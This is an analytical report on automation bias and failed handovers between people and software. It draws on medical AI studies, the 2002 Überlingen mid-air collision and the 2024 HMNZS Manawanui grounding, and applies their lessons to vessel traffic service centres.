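The sepsis studies measure how often an alarm is wrong, but not what people do when it is. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists used BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

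The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the radiology society that published the paper:

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggested rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

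The gap between the most and least experienced radiologists was 2.6 percentage points when the advice was right and about 26 points when it was wrong. A hospital that judged its radiologists on ordinary days, with a tool that was nearly always right, would conclude that the newest were as good as the most experienced. This is a strong argument against the LEAS developers' idea that good software might let traffic centres recruit operators with less time at sea.

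Every image in the experiment came with advice, so the results don't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have misjudged on their own. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* partly addresses this, because nine readers looked at the same brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent as unremarkable without it and only 23.3 per cent with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0 to 46.7 per cent, while very experienced readers stayed at 63.3. Each figure is based on only 30 readings, but the comparison makes it much more likely that the advice itself misled people.

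A VTS operator should catch some wrong alerts more easily than a radiologist would, because the operator can get new evidence from radar, radio contact with the ship and its movement over the next few minutes, while a mammogram doesn't change. But the operator may have too little time to use that evidence. Either way, the percentages above would not transfer to VTS.

Missed dangers are a separate problem, because the radiologists always had a rating to agree or disagree with, whereas an operator whose tool misses a ship gets no prompt. Some evidence suggests that the lack of a prompt also misleads people reading medical images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

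### Better screening with AI

People can often rely too much on a tool and still do better with it than without it. Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 70 per cent of images correctly on their own (an invented figure). They scored about 80 per cent with right advice and 20 per cent with wrong advice, so the tool would help them on balance if it was wrong less than about 17 per cent of the time. In the main part of the experiment, the researchers deliberately made it wrong 30 per cent of the time.

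The best evidence that a real tool can pass this test comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76, so the lighter workload does not seem to have led to more missed cancers. The trial did not measure deaths.

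MASAI is relevant to traffic centres as evidence that learned tools can help with rare events, since few women screened for breast cancer have it. In an early analysis of the first 80,033 women, the false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent with or without AI. Radiologists recalled 2.2 per cent of the women in the AI group for further tests, and a little over a quarter of those recalled had cancer. That is higher precision than in most of the sepsis results, even though the condition is much rarer. One likely reason is that a radiologist looks at the image before recalling a woman. A VTS operator could similarly check radar and chart before calling the ship, but only if the alarm came early enough.

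### Doctors trained to expect errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, that tested whether wrong advice misleads doctors even after training. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some with serious mistakes that the researchers had planted. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower.

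The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Patel, who writes a newsletter on medical AI, gives average scores of 73.3 and 84.9 per cent, a difference of 11.6 points, but also puts the loss at 14 points.

The course evidently did not make the doctors immune. It may still have helped, but the trial can't show this because it had no untrained group. The seafarers in the gyrocompass test benefited from a video on complacency, but they had only just watched it. Together, the two results suggest that an authority shouldn't count on a single course, however long, to protect its operators for years.

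The trial is most relevant to an assistant that writes explanations and suggestions, because fluent text can make a mistake sound reasonable. It is less relevant to an alarm that gives no explanation. The doctors also worked from written cases with no patient present, so they couldn't ask a question and hear hesitation in the answer, as an operator can.

Doctors can also gain little from an accurate tool. In another randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. An authority that bought a VTS tool because it was accurate in tests could likewise find that its operators did no better than before.

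### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a moving camera to search the bowel for growths called polyps. Some of these are adenomas, which can become cancer. The AI analyses the same video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Colonoscopy is more like a VTS watch than mammogram reading is, because the doctor and the software search a changing picture together, and the doctor has to keep looking where the software has marked nothing.

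In many trials, AI helps doctors find adenomas during colorectal cancer screening. Sánchez reports that in one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients, compared with 40.4 per cent without it. In another, with 1,058 patients, AI raised the rate from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent. According to the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, the gain comes largely from very small polyps, and it is still unclear whether finding them prevents deaths from cancer.

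A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. If lost skill caused the whole fall, the doctors had become about a fifth less likely to find an adenoma on their own.

That condition is far from certain, because the study was observational and a comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed between them. The mix of patients, for example, may have changed. In a Norwegian trial, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56 per cent of patients who were under surveillance after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16 per cent of those with inflammatory bowel disease. At those rates, replacing 15 of every 100 patients from the first group with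 patients from the second would lower overall detection by 6 points with no change in anyone's skill. A shift that large would be hard to overlook, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall, as could heavier workloads. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing, which seems right for a single before-and-after study.

The Norwegian trial tested the question with a stronger design. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they had stopped. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

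| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group showed a significant loss of skill afterwards, but the trial can't rule out a modest one. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. That group also had well over a year between the first and last phases, and improvement from ordinary practice in that time could have hidden some decline.

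Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that Budzyń's doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill could therefore be temporary. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI, which could explain how such a loss develops.

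Budzyń's situation is more relevant to a traffic centre, because when interference makes AIS useless, the operator was relying on the tool a minute earlier and doesn't have weeks to recover old habits. If operators have simply stopped searching the whole chart, regular watches without the tool might preserve that habit, but nobody seems to have tested this with VTS operators.

New operators might even learn from a tool. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on their own than doctors who trained without it. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. A box around a polyp is also easier to learn from than a traffic alert, because the doctor can look closely and usually see whether the software was right. If a ship turns back towards its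 lane after an alert, the operator may never find out whether the ship was in danger.

Doctors also get far more practice. In the Norwegian trial they found a polyp in about three of every ten colonoscopies, while a VTS operator can go weeks without a real emergency. This makes skill harder to keep up, with or without a tool, and a decline much harder to detect. Suppose operators at the invented centre noticed 90 per cent of dangerous transits before they had a tool and would notice only 80 per cent without it a few years later. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher would need this many dangerous transits in each period:

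(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

With 73 dangerous transits a year, that means a centre needs about 2.7 years of records from before it adopts the tool and another 2.7 years of watches without the tool afterwards. It can't get the second set from live traffic, because no centre would switch off a working tool for that long. Simulator exercises could provide both sets much sooner, if the centre runs the first ones before its operators start using the tool.

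## The Überlingen collision, 2002: a controller working with reduced systems

A VTS operator can prepare for a watch without a tool only if someone tells them it is off. On 1 July 2002 an air traffic controller in Zurich was working without an alarm that would have warned him of a coming collision, and he apparently did not know it was off. At 21:35:32 UTC a Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft bound for Brussels collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

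Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the night's events from radar, radio and cockpit recordings and interviewed the controller four times. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) is strong evidence about the equipment and the timing. The alarm was ordinary automation, so its lessons apply to machine-learning tools by analogy.

### The night in Zurich

Zurich controlled this part of German airspace under letters of agreement between the air navigation services. That night, technicians were changing the centre's upper airspace sectors, a job of about six hours. At 21:13 they began switching the workstations to fallback mode, which kept the radar picture running without some of its functions. Two minutes later, one of the two controllers on the shift went to rest in a lounge, as was usual when traffic was light, leaving the other with an assistant who was not qualified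 to direct aircraft.

A delayed Airbus then needed guiding into Friedrichshafen. The controller handled it from a second workstation, with its own radio frequency and a different radar scale, and rolled his chair between the two. The direct phone lines were off for the technical work and the backup system had a fault, so all seven of his attempts to ring Friedrichshafen failed. Meanwhile, the Tupolev and the Boeing were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet.

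To keep the two aircraft the required distance apart, the controller had to order a normal descent by 21:33:49. The missing visual alert would have appeared about 45 seconds before that. He noticed the conflict himself and told the Tupolev to descend at 21:34:49, a minute too late.

Controllers at Karlsruhe, the neighbouring German centre, saw the danger earlier. Their alarm went off at 21:33:24, and from 21:33:36 they tried eleven times to phone Zurich. Nobody had told them that the lines were off. The lines came back at 21:34:37, but nobody told the Zurich controller, and he did not answer the calls that then came through. BFU thinks he very probably ignored the ringing because he believed the system was still out of service.

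### What the controller had been told

| Function | State that night | What the controller knew |
|---|---|---|
| Visual conflict alert | Off | Not aware that it was off |
| Minimum distance between aircraft at the same level | Raised from 5 to 7 nautical miles | Knew |
| Automatic matching of radar targets to flight plans | Off | Noticed when the Boeing lost its label, and tried to restore it by hand |
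| Direct phone lines | Off from 21:23 to 21:34:37 | Had agreed to the switch-off, but not told of the return |
| Backup phone system | Faulty | Found out when his calls failed |
| Extra specialists in the room | Present | Did not know that they could help him |

The centre had issued written instructions about the new sectors and a memorandum that mentioned fallback mode. Neither controller had read them. The BFU considers this relatively unimportant, because the documents did not explain which functions would be unavailable. The spoken briefing did not explain this either. Several Zurich controllers knew too little about fallback mode, which their training did not regularly cover.

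BFU is inconsistent about whether the controller knew that the visual alert was unavailable. It writes in one passage that he was not aware of this, but in the summary that he remembered it "only later on", which implies that he had once known. A later review, *Final Report*, found minor ambiguities and inconsistencies in the English version of BFU's report, and this may be one of them. The difference affects the remedy, because a good briefing helps a controller who never knew, but one who knew and forgot needs a reminder on the screen.

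One conflict alarm worked and sounded over a loudspeaker at 21:35:00, 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. It sounded only once and did not require acknowledgement. The controller had already acted by then, so hearing it would probably not have changed the outcome.

### When silence counts as evidence

People who work with a reliable alarm come to treat its silence as information. This is reasonable while the alarm is running. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that two aircraft on the screen are heading for each other, and the alarm catches 95 per cent of such conflicts. Ignoring false alarms, the chance of a conflict when the alarm is silent is:

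(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99) = 0.05 per cent, or about 1 in 2,000

If the alarm is off, its silence gives no information and the chance is still 1 in 100. A controller who doesn't know it is off will underestimate the danger by a factor of 20.

This can make a hidden outage worse than having no alarm at all. In the invented example of the VTS assistant, an operator working alone missed 10 of every 100 dangers, while a complacent operator noticed only 30 per cent of what the assistant missed. If that assistant stops without warning, the complacent operator misses 70. With the assistant working, the same operator misses 3.5, so on average the assistant still helps unless hidden outages take up more than about a tenth of the time:

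3.5 × (1 − p) + 70 × p = 10, which gives p = 9.8 per cent

A centre could therefore have a tool that reduces accidents over the year and is still dangerous on the night of an update.

It is uncertain whether the Zurich controller took the lack of an alert to mean there was no conflict. BFU does not claim that he did, and its account points more to distraction by the Airbus and the phones. It suggests only that a controller who knows the alert is off may plan more cautiously. The Zurich controller, for example, might have asked his colleague to stay. BFU also judged fallback mode technically good enough for safe operation, since controllers must be able to work without a conflict alert, and it did not list the missing alert among the causes. That judgment seems right about the equipment, but it assumes that the people using it know which functions are unavailable.

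### Climb or descend

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of ground controllers. When two aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS computers coordinate so that one crew receives an order to climb and the other to descend.

Seven seconds after the controller began telling the Tupolev to descend, TCAS issued a command for it to climb and for the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's captain followed the controller, although another pilot, who had no official duties on that flight, twice pointed out the TCAS command to climb. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

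The controller's instruction conflicted with the TCAS advice, but either alone would have prevented the collision. BFU concludes that the instruction would still have worked if TCAS had not reacted. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately.

The rules were not clear enough about whether a crew should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but also described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions. International guidance left pilots room to use their own judgment. The BFU holds that a TCAS order must always take priority, because the crew has no better basis for a decision and no time to discuss it.

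A priority rule would have told the captain which instruction to follow, but the controller still would not have known about the TCAS orders. International procedures already required controllers to stop influencing an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported a TCAS order. But TCAS sent nothing to the ground automatically, so the controller depended on a radio call. The Boeing's crew made that call at 21:35:19, just as the Airbus was calling on the other frequency, and the controller did not hear it. His radar refreshed every 12 seconds and would not have shown the Boeing's descent clearly until 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision.

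### New assistants for controllers

Researchers are now designing AI assistants for air traffic control, which would give controllers another source of advice and more operating states to keep track of. *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish workshop in which two controllers tried an assistant in a simulator and other specialists commented. They found it workable for arranging a route with a neighbouring sector, but were wary of letting it resolve conflicts between aircraft, because any aircraft could ask for a new route at any time and they did not know how the assistant would react. They also worried about losing their skills if it handled most conflicts and handed back the difficult ones.

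The participants preferred a more routine task for the assistant, which they designed themselves. The assistant would watch for a chance for an aircraft to take a shorter route clear of restricted areas, a wait that can last 30 minutes. The controller would then spend about ten seconds checking that route for other traffic. The workshop was too small to show how controllers would use such a tool, but the division of work is sensible because a failure of the assistant would waste fuel rather than reduce safety.

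Each message in the first two scenarios had a timer, and if the controller did not respond in time, the assistant took a default action. Using silence as information in this way deserves more caution, because at Zurich the controller could easily have been at the other workstation when the timer ran out. For anything urgent, a better default would be to alert a second person.

Another assistant, CODA, changes its own level of automation. It estimates a controller's workload, stress and fatigue from brain activity, skin conductance and pulse, then uses these estimates and the traffic load to choose between no automation, partial delegation and full delegation. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulator trials showed this approach can balance workload and keep controllers aware of the traffic. Causse, Imbert and colleagues helped to build several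 of the assistants they review, so independent trials would be more convincing.

CODA's screen shows which flights and tasks belong to the controller and which to the software. That would be useful on a night like the one in Zurich, when nobody was watching two of the three aircraft. But an assistant may need data that a fallback mode removes. One that relied on flight plans matched to radar would have been least able to take over at Zurich when the controller was busiest.

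The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, sorts AI in air traffic management into levels. As Lundberg and colleagues describe its 2023 roadmap, software at level 1 gathers, analyses and presents information. At level 2 it takes on tasks people delegate to it or collaborates with them, and at level 3 it works autonomously, with or without human monitoring. LEAS would be at level 1, while a VTS assistant that an operator trusted to send messages to ships would be at level 2. These levels describe how people and software share work while the software runs. A centre also has to decide who takes back each delegated task when the software stops.

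### Reduced states in a VTS

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft and must keep them a set distance apart, whereas a VTS mostly informs and advises, and the ship's master decides. A VTS operator also has more time. The Überlingen aircraft closed at about 710 knots, a speed that covers 10 nautical miles in 51 seconds. Two ships closing at 20 knots, as in the Hjeltefjord collision, would take half an hour to cover the same distance. The extra time helps only if somebody is watching the traffic, and an operator whose tool gives no alert may not be.

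The following suggestions for a VTS are inferences from Zurich, not an established standard. They assume that the centre's ordinary CPA alarm still works:

| State of the learned tool | Message on the console | Who must know | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off for an update | "No unusual-movement alerts since 02:10. CPA alarm working. Expected back 03:00." | Everyone on watch, the supervisor, the technicians and neighbouring centres that rely on its alerts | A second operator stays at a console until a test alert gets through |
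| Radar feed lost | "No alerts for ships without AIS. AIS positions not checked against radar." | The same people, and ships if the centre can't provide its usual service | A second operator, with time to check positions by radio and camera |
| Older model running | "March model. Off-route alerts unreliable in the lane opened in June." | Everyone on watch, repeated at each change of watch | Normal staffing if traffic in the new lane is light, otherwise a second operator |

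Each message names the lost function because an operator may have forgotten what "fallback mode" means. Running on the older model is the hardest case to notice because that model still raises alarms, and an operator who hears one may conclude that the whole tool is working.

The display should also show when the tool is working, for instance with "64 ships checked at 03:12:40". This message has to confirm that the whole chain is working. At Zurich the main radar computer kept running after the technicians had cut its link to the workstations, so a status light connected only to that computer would have stayed green. A VTS could send a harmless test alert through the system every few minutes and have the console warn the operator if none arrives.

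Telling people that a function is available again is as important as telling them that it is unavailable, as the unanswered calls from Karlsruhe showed. The centre should also record which model was running and which notices were on screen. Zurich's system did not record whether the loudspeaker alert was on or what the fallback display showed.

Somebody on watch also needs the authority to refuse the work. The Zurich controller first refused when a technician asked to switch off the phones, because he needed them. A few minutes later the departing system manager asked again, assuring him that the backup was available and the lines would be back in about 15 minutes, and the controller agreed. It would be sensible to require a test of the backup first, though that might not have helped here, because the fault developed while the main lines were off.

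Light traffic is a poor reason to leave one person alone during such work. The BFU considers that one controller could normally have handled the three aircraft safely, but it concluded that fallback mode, the phone trouble and the late Airbus together called for at least one more controller at work. Zurich's daytime rules for a controller working alone required a supervisor to monitor the load and be able to help, but there was no supervisor at night. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the centre, accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management.

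Twenty ships in a VTS area form 190 pairs, far too many for an operator to check by hand every few minutes. If the CPA alarm is also off, at least a second operator is needed, and that person should be in the room. The resting controller at Zurich was out of earshot, and BFU thought a colleague would probably hesitate to wake him. The specialists in the room did not help either, because nobody had told the controller why they were there.

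A VTS also needs a rule for conflicting advice. An operator might recommend a turn to starboard while a decision aid on the bridge, such as AIM, suggests slowing down. Each master has the final say, but that does little to prevent two masters from following different advice. The operator could first ask each master what they intend to do. Once a master reports taking avoiding action, the operator would pass on facts, such as the other ship's movements, and recommend something different only if the action was clearly failing. During an update, the same problem can arise inside the centre if the old and new models run side by side and disagree. Only one should sound alarms, while the other records its results for the technicians.

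Neighbouring centres can do more at sea than Karlsruhe could. Karlsruhe's controllers had to coordinate with Zurich before acting outside their own area, and the BFU agreed that a general warning on the emergency frequency would probably have caused confusion without preventing the collision. A neighbouring VTS within radio range could call the ships directly and give them information without issuing orders. The two centres would have to agree in advance when this is allowed, and each should tell the other before starting work that will take a function out of service.

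## The loss of HMNZS Manawanui, 2024: who or what was steering

The New Zealand navy's survey ship *Manawanui* ran onto a reef off Samoa on 5 October 2024 while its officers were trying to turn it away. They did not know that the autopilot was on, much as the Zurich controller apparently did not know that his alarm was off. The ship sank the next day. All 75 people on board survived.

The autopilot simply held a set heading, without machine learning, and the confusion arose on a ship's bridge, not in a traffic centre. The timeline is reliable because the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* could check witnesses' accounts against the ship's voyage recorder, which had stored the conversation on the bridge and the movements of the thrusters. The timings from one ship don't apply to a VTS, but people can lose track of who has control wherever they share it with software.

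### The last turn

*Manawanui* was surveying uncharted water beside Sinalei Reef. It steered with two azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to push in any direction. When an officer steered by hand, both thrusters followed the bridge controls. On autopilot, the port thruster pointed fore and aft while the starboard one kept the ship on its heading. From this difference, the Court worked out when the recording showed the autopilot was on. It concluded that the ship switched between autopilot and hand steering three times in the seven minutes before 18:13:08, which would have made it easy to lose track of which was in use.

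| Time | On the bridge | The ship |
|---|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The officer in charge of the ship turns it to starboard by hand | Comes round to 340 degrees, towards the reef |
| 18:13:08 | The autopilot goes on | Holds 340 degrees |
| 18:13:36 | The officer and his supervisor discuss machinery breakdown drills | Holds 340 degrees |
| 18:14:47 | The officer moves the controls to turn to starboard | The thrusters do not follow |
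| 18:15:20 | Nobody comments on an alarm from the electronic chart | Holds 340 degrees |
| 18:15:57 | The officer reports "no steering to starboard" | Holds 340 degrees, with more power |
| 18:16:43 | The officer orders both thrusters astern and adds power | The thrusters keep pushing ahead |
| 18:16:55 | The supervisor calls the captain | Speeds up |
| 18:17:20 | The captain arrives and hears that the ship is on full astern and not stopping | Speeds up |
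| 18:17:59 | The captain tells the officer to turn instead of going astern | Hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | The autopilot goes off | The thrusters respond again |

When the officer tried to stop the ship, it sped up from about 6 knots to nearly 11. The thrusters had to swivel round to drive the ship astern, but the autopilot kept them pointing ahead, and the extra power still reached them.

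After the first impact, the ship travelled another 365 metres, striking the reef repeatedly. The crew then tried the backup controls and sent people aft to the steering compartment. Nearly ten minutes after the grounding, someone on the bridge first asked about taking the ship out of "auto".

### A fault that looked like another fault

The recorder shows a clear gap between the thruster angle that the officer ordered and the actual angle. A broken thruster would produce the same gap, so the officers could not tell from this reading which problem they had. The steady heading was a better clue, because a ship that had lost its steering would probably have started to swing in a wind of 20 to 25 knots on its starboard quarter.

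It is harder to establish how clearly the console showed that the autopilot was on. The chart alarm had been sounding for more than two and a half minutes when the ship struck the reef, so another light or buzzer might not have helped much.

A written procedure would have exposed the mistake. The thruster-failure card in the New Zealand Defence Force's *Manawanui Bridge Check Off Cards* (2025), copied from the navy's navigation manual, begins with taking manual control of the ship and testing the thruster. If the thruster still can't be steered, the next step is to remove all thrust from it and, if both thrusters are affected, to stop the ship. The officers instead raised the power to 75, then 80, then 100 per cent, which would have been wrong even if the thrusters had failed.

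The crew may still have had time to recover when the officer reported that he had no steering. The ship was two minutes from the reef, and its previous turn, of at least 60 degrees, had taken less than two minutes with manual steering.

### What the crew had learned

The Court found gaps in the training of all three people directing the ship. The captain and the supervisor did not hold the navy's endorsement for *Manawanui*, which certifies that an officer understands that ship's systems and handling. The supervisor had not completed all the azimuth thruster courses. The officer in charge of the ship held an endorsement, but he had not completed the required courses either, and the Court concluded that he was not eligible for it. No authoritative document set out the minimum qualifications for serving on the ship.

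The crew had planned to practise machinery breakdowns that morning but cancelled the exercise because the ship was so close to the reef. That was a sensible precaution for a drill, but it raises the question of why they were surveying there without having practised. The supervisor brought up breakdown drills at 18:13:36, less than half a minute after the autopilot went on, which may also have led the officer to think of mechanical failure.

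Better training would probably have helped, but some evidence weighs against relying on it alone. An officer who had a valid endorsement and had completed a thruster course came to the bridge with the captain, and another endorsed officer later took over the controls. The autopilot stayed on for about ten minutes after the first of them arrived. Both joined a team already treating the problem as a thruster failure.

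In the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), the Chief of Navy, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, said that ships in the fleet differ so much that sailors have to learn new procedures each time they change ships. According to the Defence Force's *Assembling Authority Comments* (2026), he accepted all the Court's recommendations, which include minimum qualifications for every position on board and set criteria for assessing training.

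The Court could not decide guilt. Three officers have since faced charges, and the captain denies those against her, according to Baird Maritime's *Three Royal New Zealand Navy officers to face court martial over Manawanui*.

### Three ways for a handover to fail

*Manawanui*'s crew did not know who had control, called the captain too late, and described the situation to her incorrectly when she arrived. These failures should be considered separately because a remedy for one may not fix the others.

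The officer wrongly believed he was steering from 18:14:47, and nobody corrected him for almost 13 minutes. VTS operators can be just as wrong about who is dealing with a ship. At Fedje, staff regarded the tanker's departure as the pilot's business. An operator using a digital assistant might assume that the software had already warned a ship when the warning still needed approval.

**People can take over too late.** The supervisor called the captain 128 seconds after the first failed attempt to turn, which left 64 seconds before the ship hit the reef. People can also lose time because they don't know how to take control. The New Zealand ferry *Aratere* grounded in June 2024, weeks after receiving a new steering control system. The crew realised it was heading for the shore but did not know how to control the autopilot, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Fines Ferry Operator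 for Grounding and Lack of Crew Training* (2026). The ferry's operator, KiwiRail, pleaded guilty to two safety charges.

**Taking over without enough information.** *Manawanui*'s captain reached the bridge 39 seconds before the impact. The officer told her that the ship was on full astern but not stopping, had no steerage way, and was moving at 10 knots and speeding up. These were symptoms, and none of them indicated that the autopilot was on. Her order to turn instead of going astern was reasonable, but it could not work with the autopilot on. A VTS operator is in a similar position if the software shows only a "collision risk" alert and omits that one ship has already agreed to slow down.

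More time helps when someone takes over late, but it may not help people who have misunderstood the situation, as the ten minutes after the grounding showed.

### A time budget for two ships

If two ships are meeting head-on at 12 knots each and neither crew has reacted, they close at 24 knots, or 0.4 nautical miles a minute. An alert at 4 nautical miles therefore leaves 10 minutes before they meet.

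Part of that time has to go on the manoeuvre. If each ship turns 20 degrees to starboard, it moves sideways at:

12 × sin 20° = 4.1 knots, or 0.068 miles a minute

To pass half a mile apart, each ship has to move a quarter of a mile sideways. This takes about 3.7 minutes, ignoring the time a ship needs to start swinging. If only one ship turns, it has to cover the whole half mile, which takes 7.3 minutes.

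The other times in this table are invented:

| Step | Operator already watching the two ships | Operator busy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 0.5 min | 2 min |
| Understand the situation | 1 min | 3 min |
| Call both ships and hear them repeat the message | 1 min | 2 min |
| Officers decide and start to turn | 1 min | 1 min |
| Both ships move a quarter of a mile sideways | 3.7 min | 3.7 min |
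| Total | 7.2 min | 11.7 min |
| Left over from 10 minutes | 2.8 min | −1.7 min |

Despite the negative figure, the busy operator's ships can still avoid a collision, because they have two minutes to turn before they meet, enough to pass about 0.27 miles apart. If only one ship responds, they pass at half that distance, about 250 metres, which is uncomfortably close for large ships.

On these figures, the busy operator needs the alert at 4.7 miles. The AUTOMON operators, who said they would need 10 to 15 minutes in a grounding scenario, would want it at 4 to 6 miles if they needed the same time here. A centre can time its own operators in a simulator to replace the invented times. It should time them while they are working on something else, because an operator waiting for the alert will respond much faster.

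### Taking over a ship from shore

The same problem is more acute when ships are supervised remotely. An operator in a remote operation centre watches one or more ships that mostly steer themselves, and has to take control when the automation makes a mistake or reaches its limits. There are few measured success rates for these takeovers, so nobody can yet say with confidence how many ships one person can supervise or how much warning they need.

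The planned simulator study listed by CORDIS, in which an automated ship makes a deliberately flawed decision, should provide some evidence. Participants will first navigate by hand to set a baseline, and some will also receive training in when to trust the automation. The researchers will compare ships' officers with technically trained people who have never worked at sea, and aim to produce thresholds for when a supervisor should override the ship. The published plan does not give the number of ships per person or the time available, and there are no results yet.

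The participants will probably do somewhat better than real supervisors would, because they will have steered by hand shortly before the fault, whereas a real supervisor may have watched uneventful passages for weeks. Only 18 of 60 participants in the Newcastle gyrocompass test recognised the fault, which suggests that people may still do poorly, although those participants were watching a single ship from its bridge.

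The number of ships matters more than it may seem. Suppose each ship needs a takeover once every 50 hours on average, at random, and each takeover occupies the supervisor for 20 minutes. With n ships, the chance that another one needs help before the first takeover ends is:

1 − e^(−(n − 1) × (1/3) / 50)

With three ships this is 1.3 per cent, and with ten it is 5.8 per cent. Ten ships also need takeovers more often, so one supervisor would face two takeovers at once about every 1,260 hours with three ships and about every 86 hours with ten, which is nearly 15 times as often.

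Even this is optimistic, because takeovers don't always happen at random. GNSS interference can affect every ship in an area within the same minute. An experiment that hands over one ship at a time would miss this, as would a VTS exercise with only one alert.

### Whom the VTS operator calls

The person in command of an autonomous ship may be in an office in another country rather than on the bridge. IALA's draft guideline *VTS Interaction with a Mix of Conventional, Automated and Autonomous Ships* (2024) proposes that traffic centres know at all times who is in command of each ship and how to reach them. The operator's decision support software should be able to display both. The operator calls the ship if the master is on board, and the remote operation centre if the master is there. The VTS also has to know when more than one remote centre can control the same ship.

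IALA wants centres to be able to use both voice and digital messages. A digital message may go from one computer to another without a person reading it, so an automatic acknowledgement is weak evidence that anyone has understood. Other ships also can't overhear a digital message as they can a VHF call. IALA's answer is to ensure that every ship gets the same message, if necessary by sending it by voice and digitally at the same time. This is sensible, but it gives the operator two tasks when time is short.

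The draft contains much less about what happens when the ship's own automation fails. IALA wants the VTS to be able to receive and display information from the remote centre if that centre loses its link to the ship. For emergencies in general, it advises only that each VTS consider whether its internal procedures reflect the mix of ships.

A remote centre that has lost its link to the ship can still answer the phone and repeat a message correctly, but it can't turn the ship. The VTS operator could easily take the reply as a sign that the ship is about to turn, much as *Manawanui*'s officer assumed that moving the controls would work. The operator should ask the remote centre whether it currently has control, then watch the radar to see whether the ship turns.

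The operator also needs to know whether the ship, in its fallback mode, will stop, anchor or carry on along its route by itself. A ship that stops in a narrow channel can endanger the one behind it, which at 12 knots will cover a mile in five minutes. The VTS should get this information before the ship enters its area, because a remote centre dealing with a failure may be too busy to explain it.

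The time budget also suggests that when the operator isn't sure who controls one ship, it is usually better to call the other ship first if its crew will certainly answer. Suppose one of the two ships meeting head-on is autonomous and has lost its link, and the operator is already watching them. If the operator calls the crewed ship immediately, it has 6.5 minutes to turn and passes 0.44 miles clear. If the operator first spends two minutes trying to reach the remote centre, the gap falls to 0.31 miles.

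### What would help

Alerting earlier is the most obvious way to gain time. In the head-on example, an alert at 6 miles would leave 15 minutes instead of 10. But if ships are spread evenly over open water, there are 2.25 times as many within 6 miles as within 4, and the software has to predict their movements further ahead. Both tend to increase false alarms. A centre could limit these by giving the early alert silently and sounding an alarm only if nobody has dealt with the situation by 4 miles.

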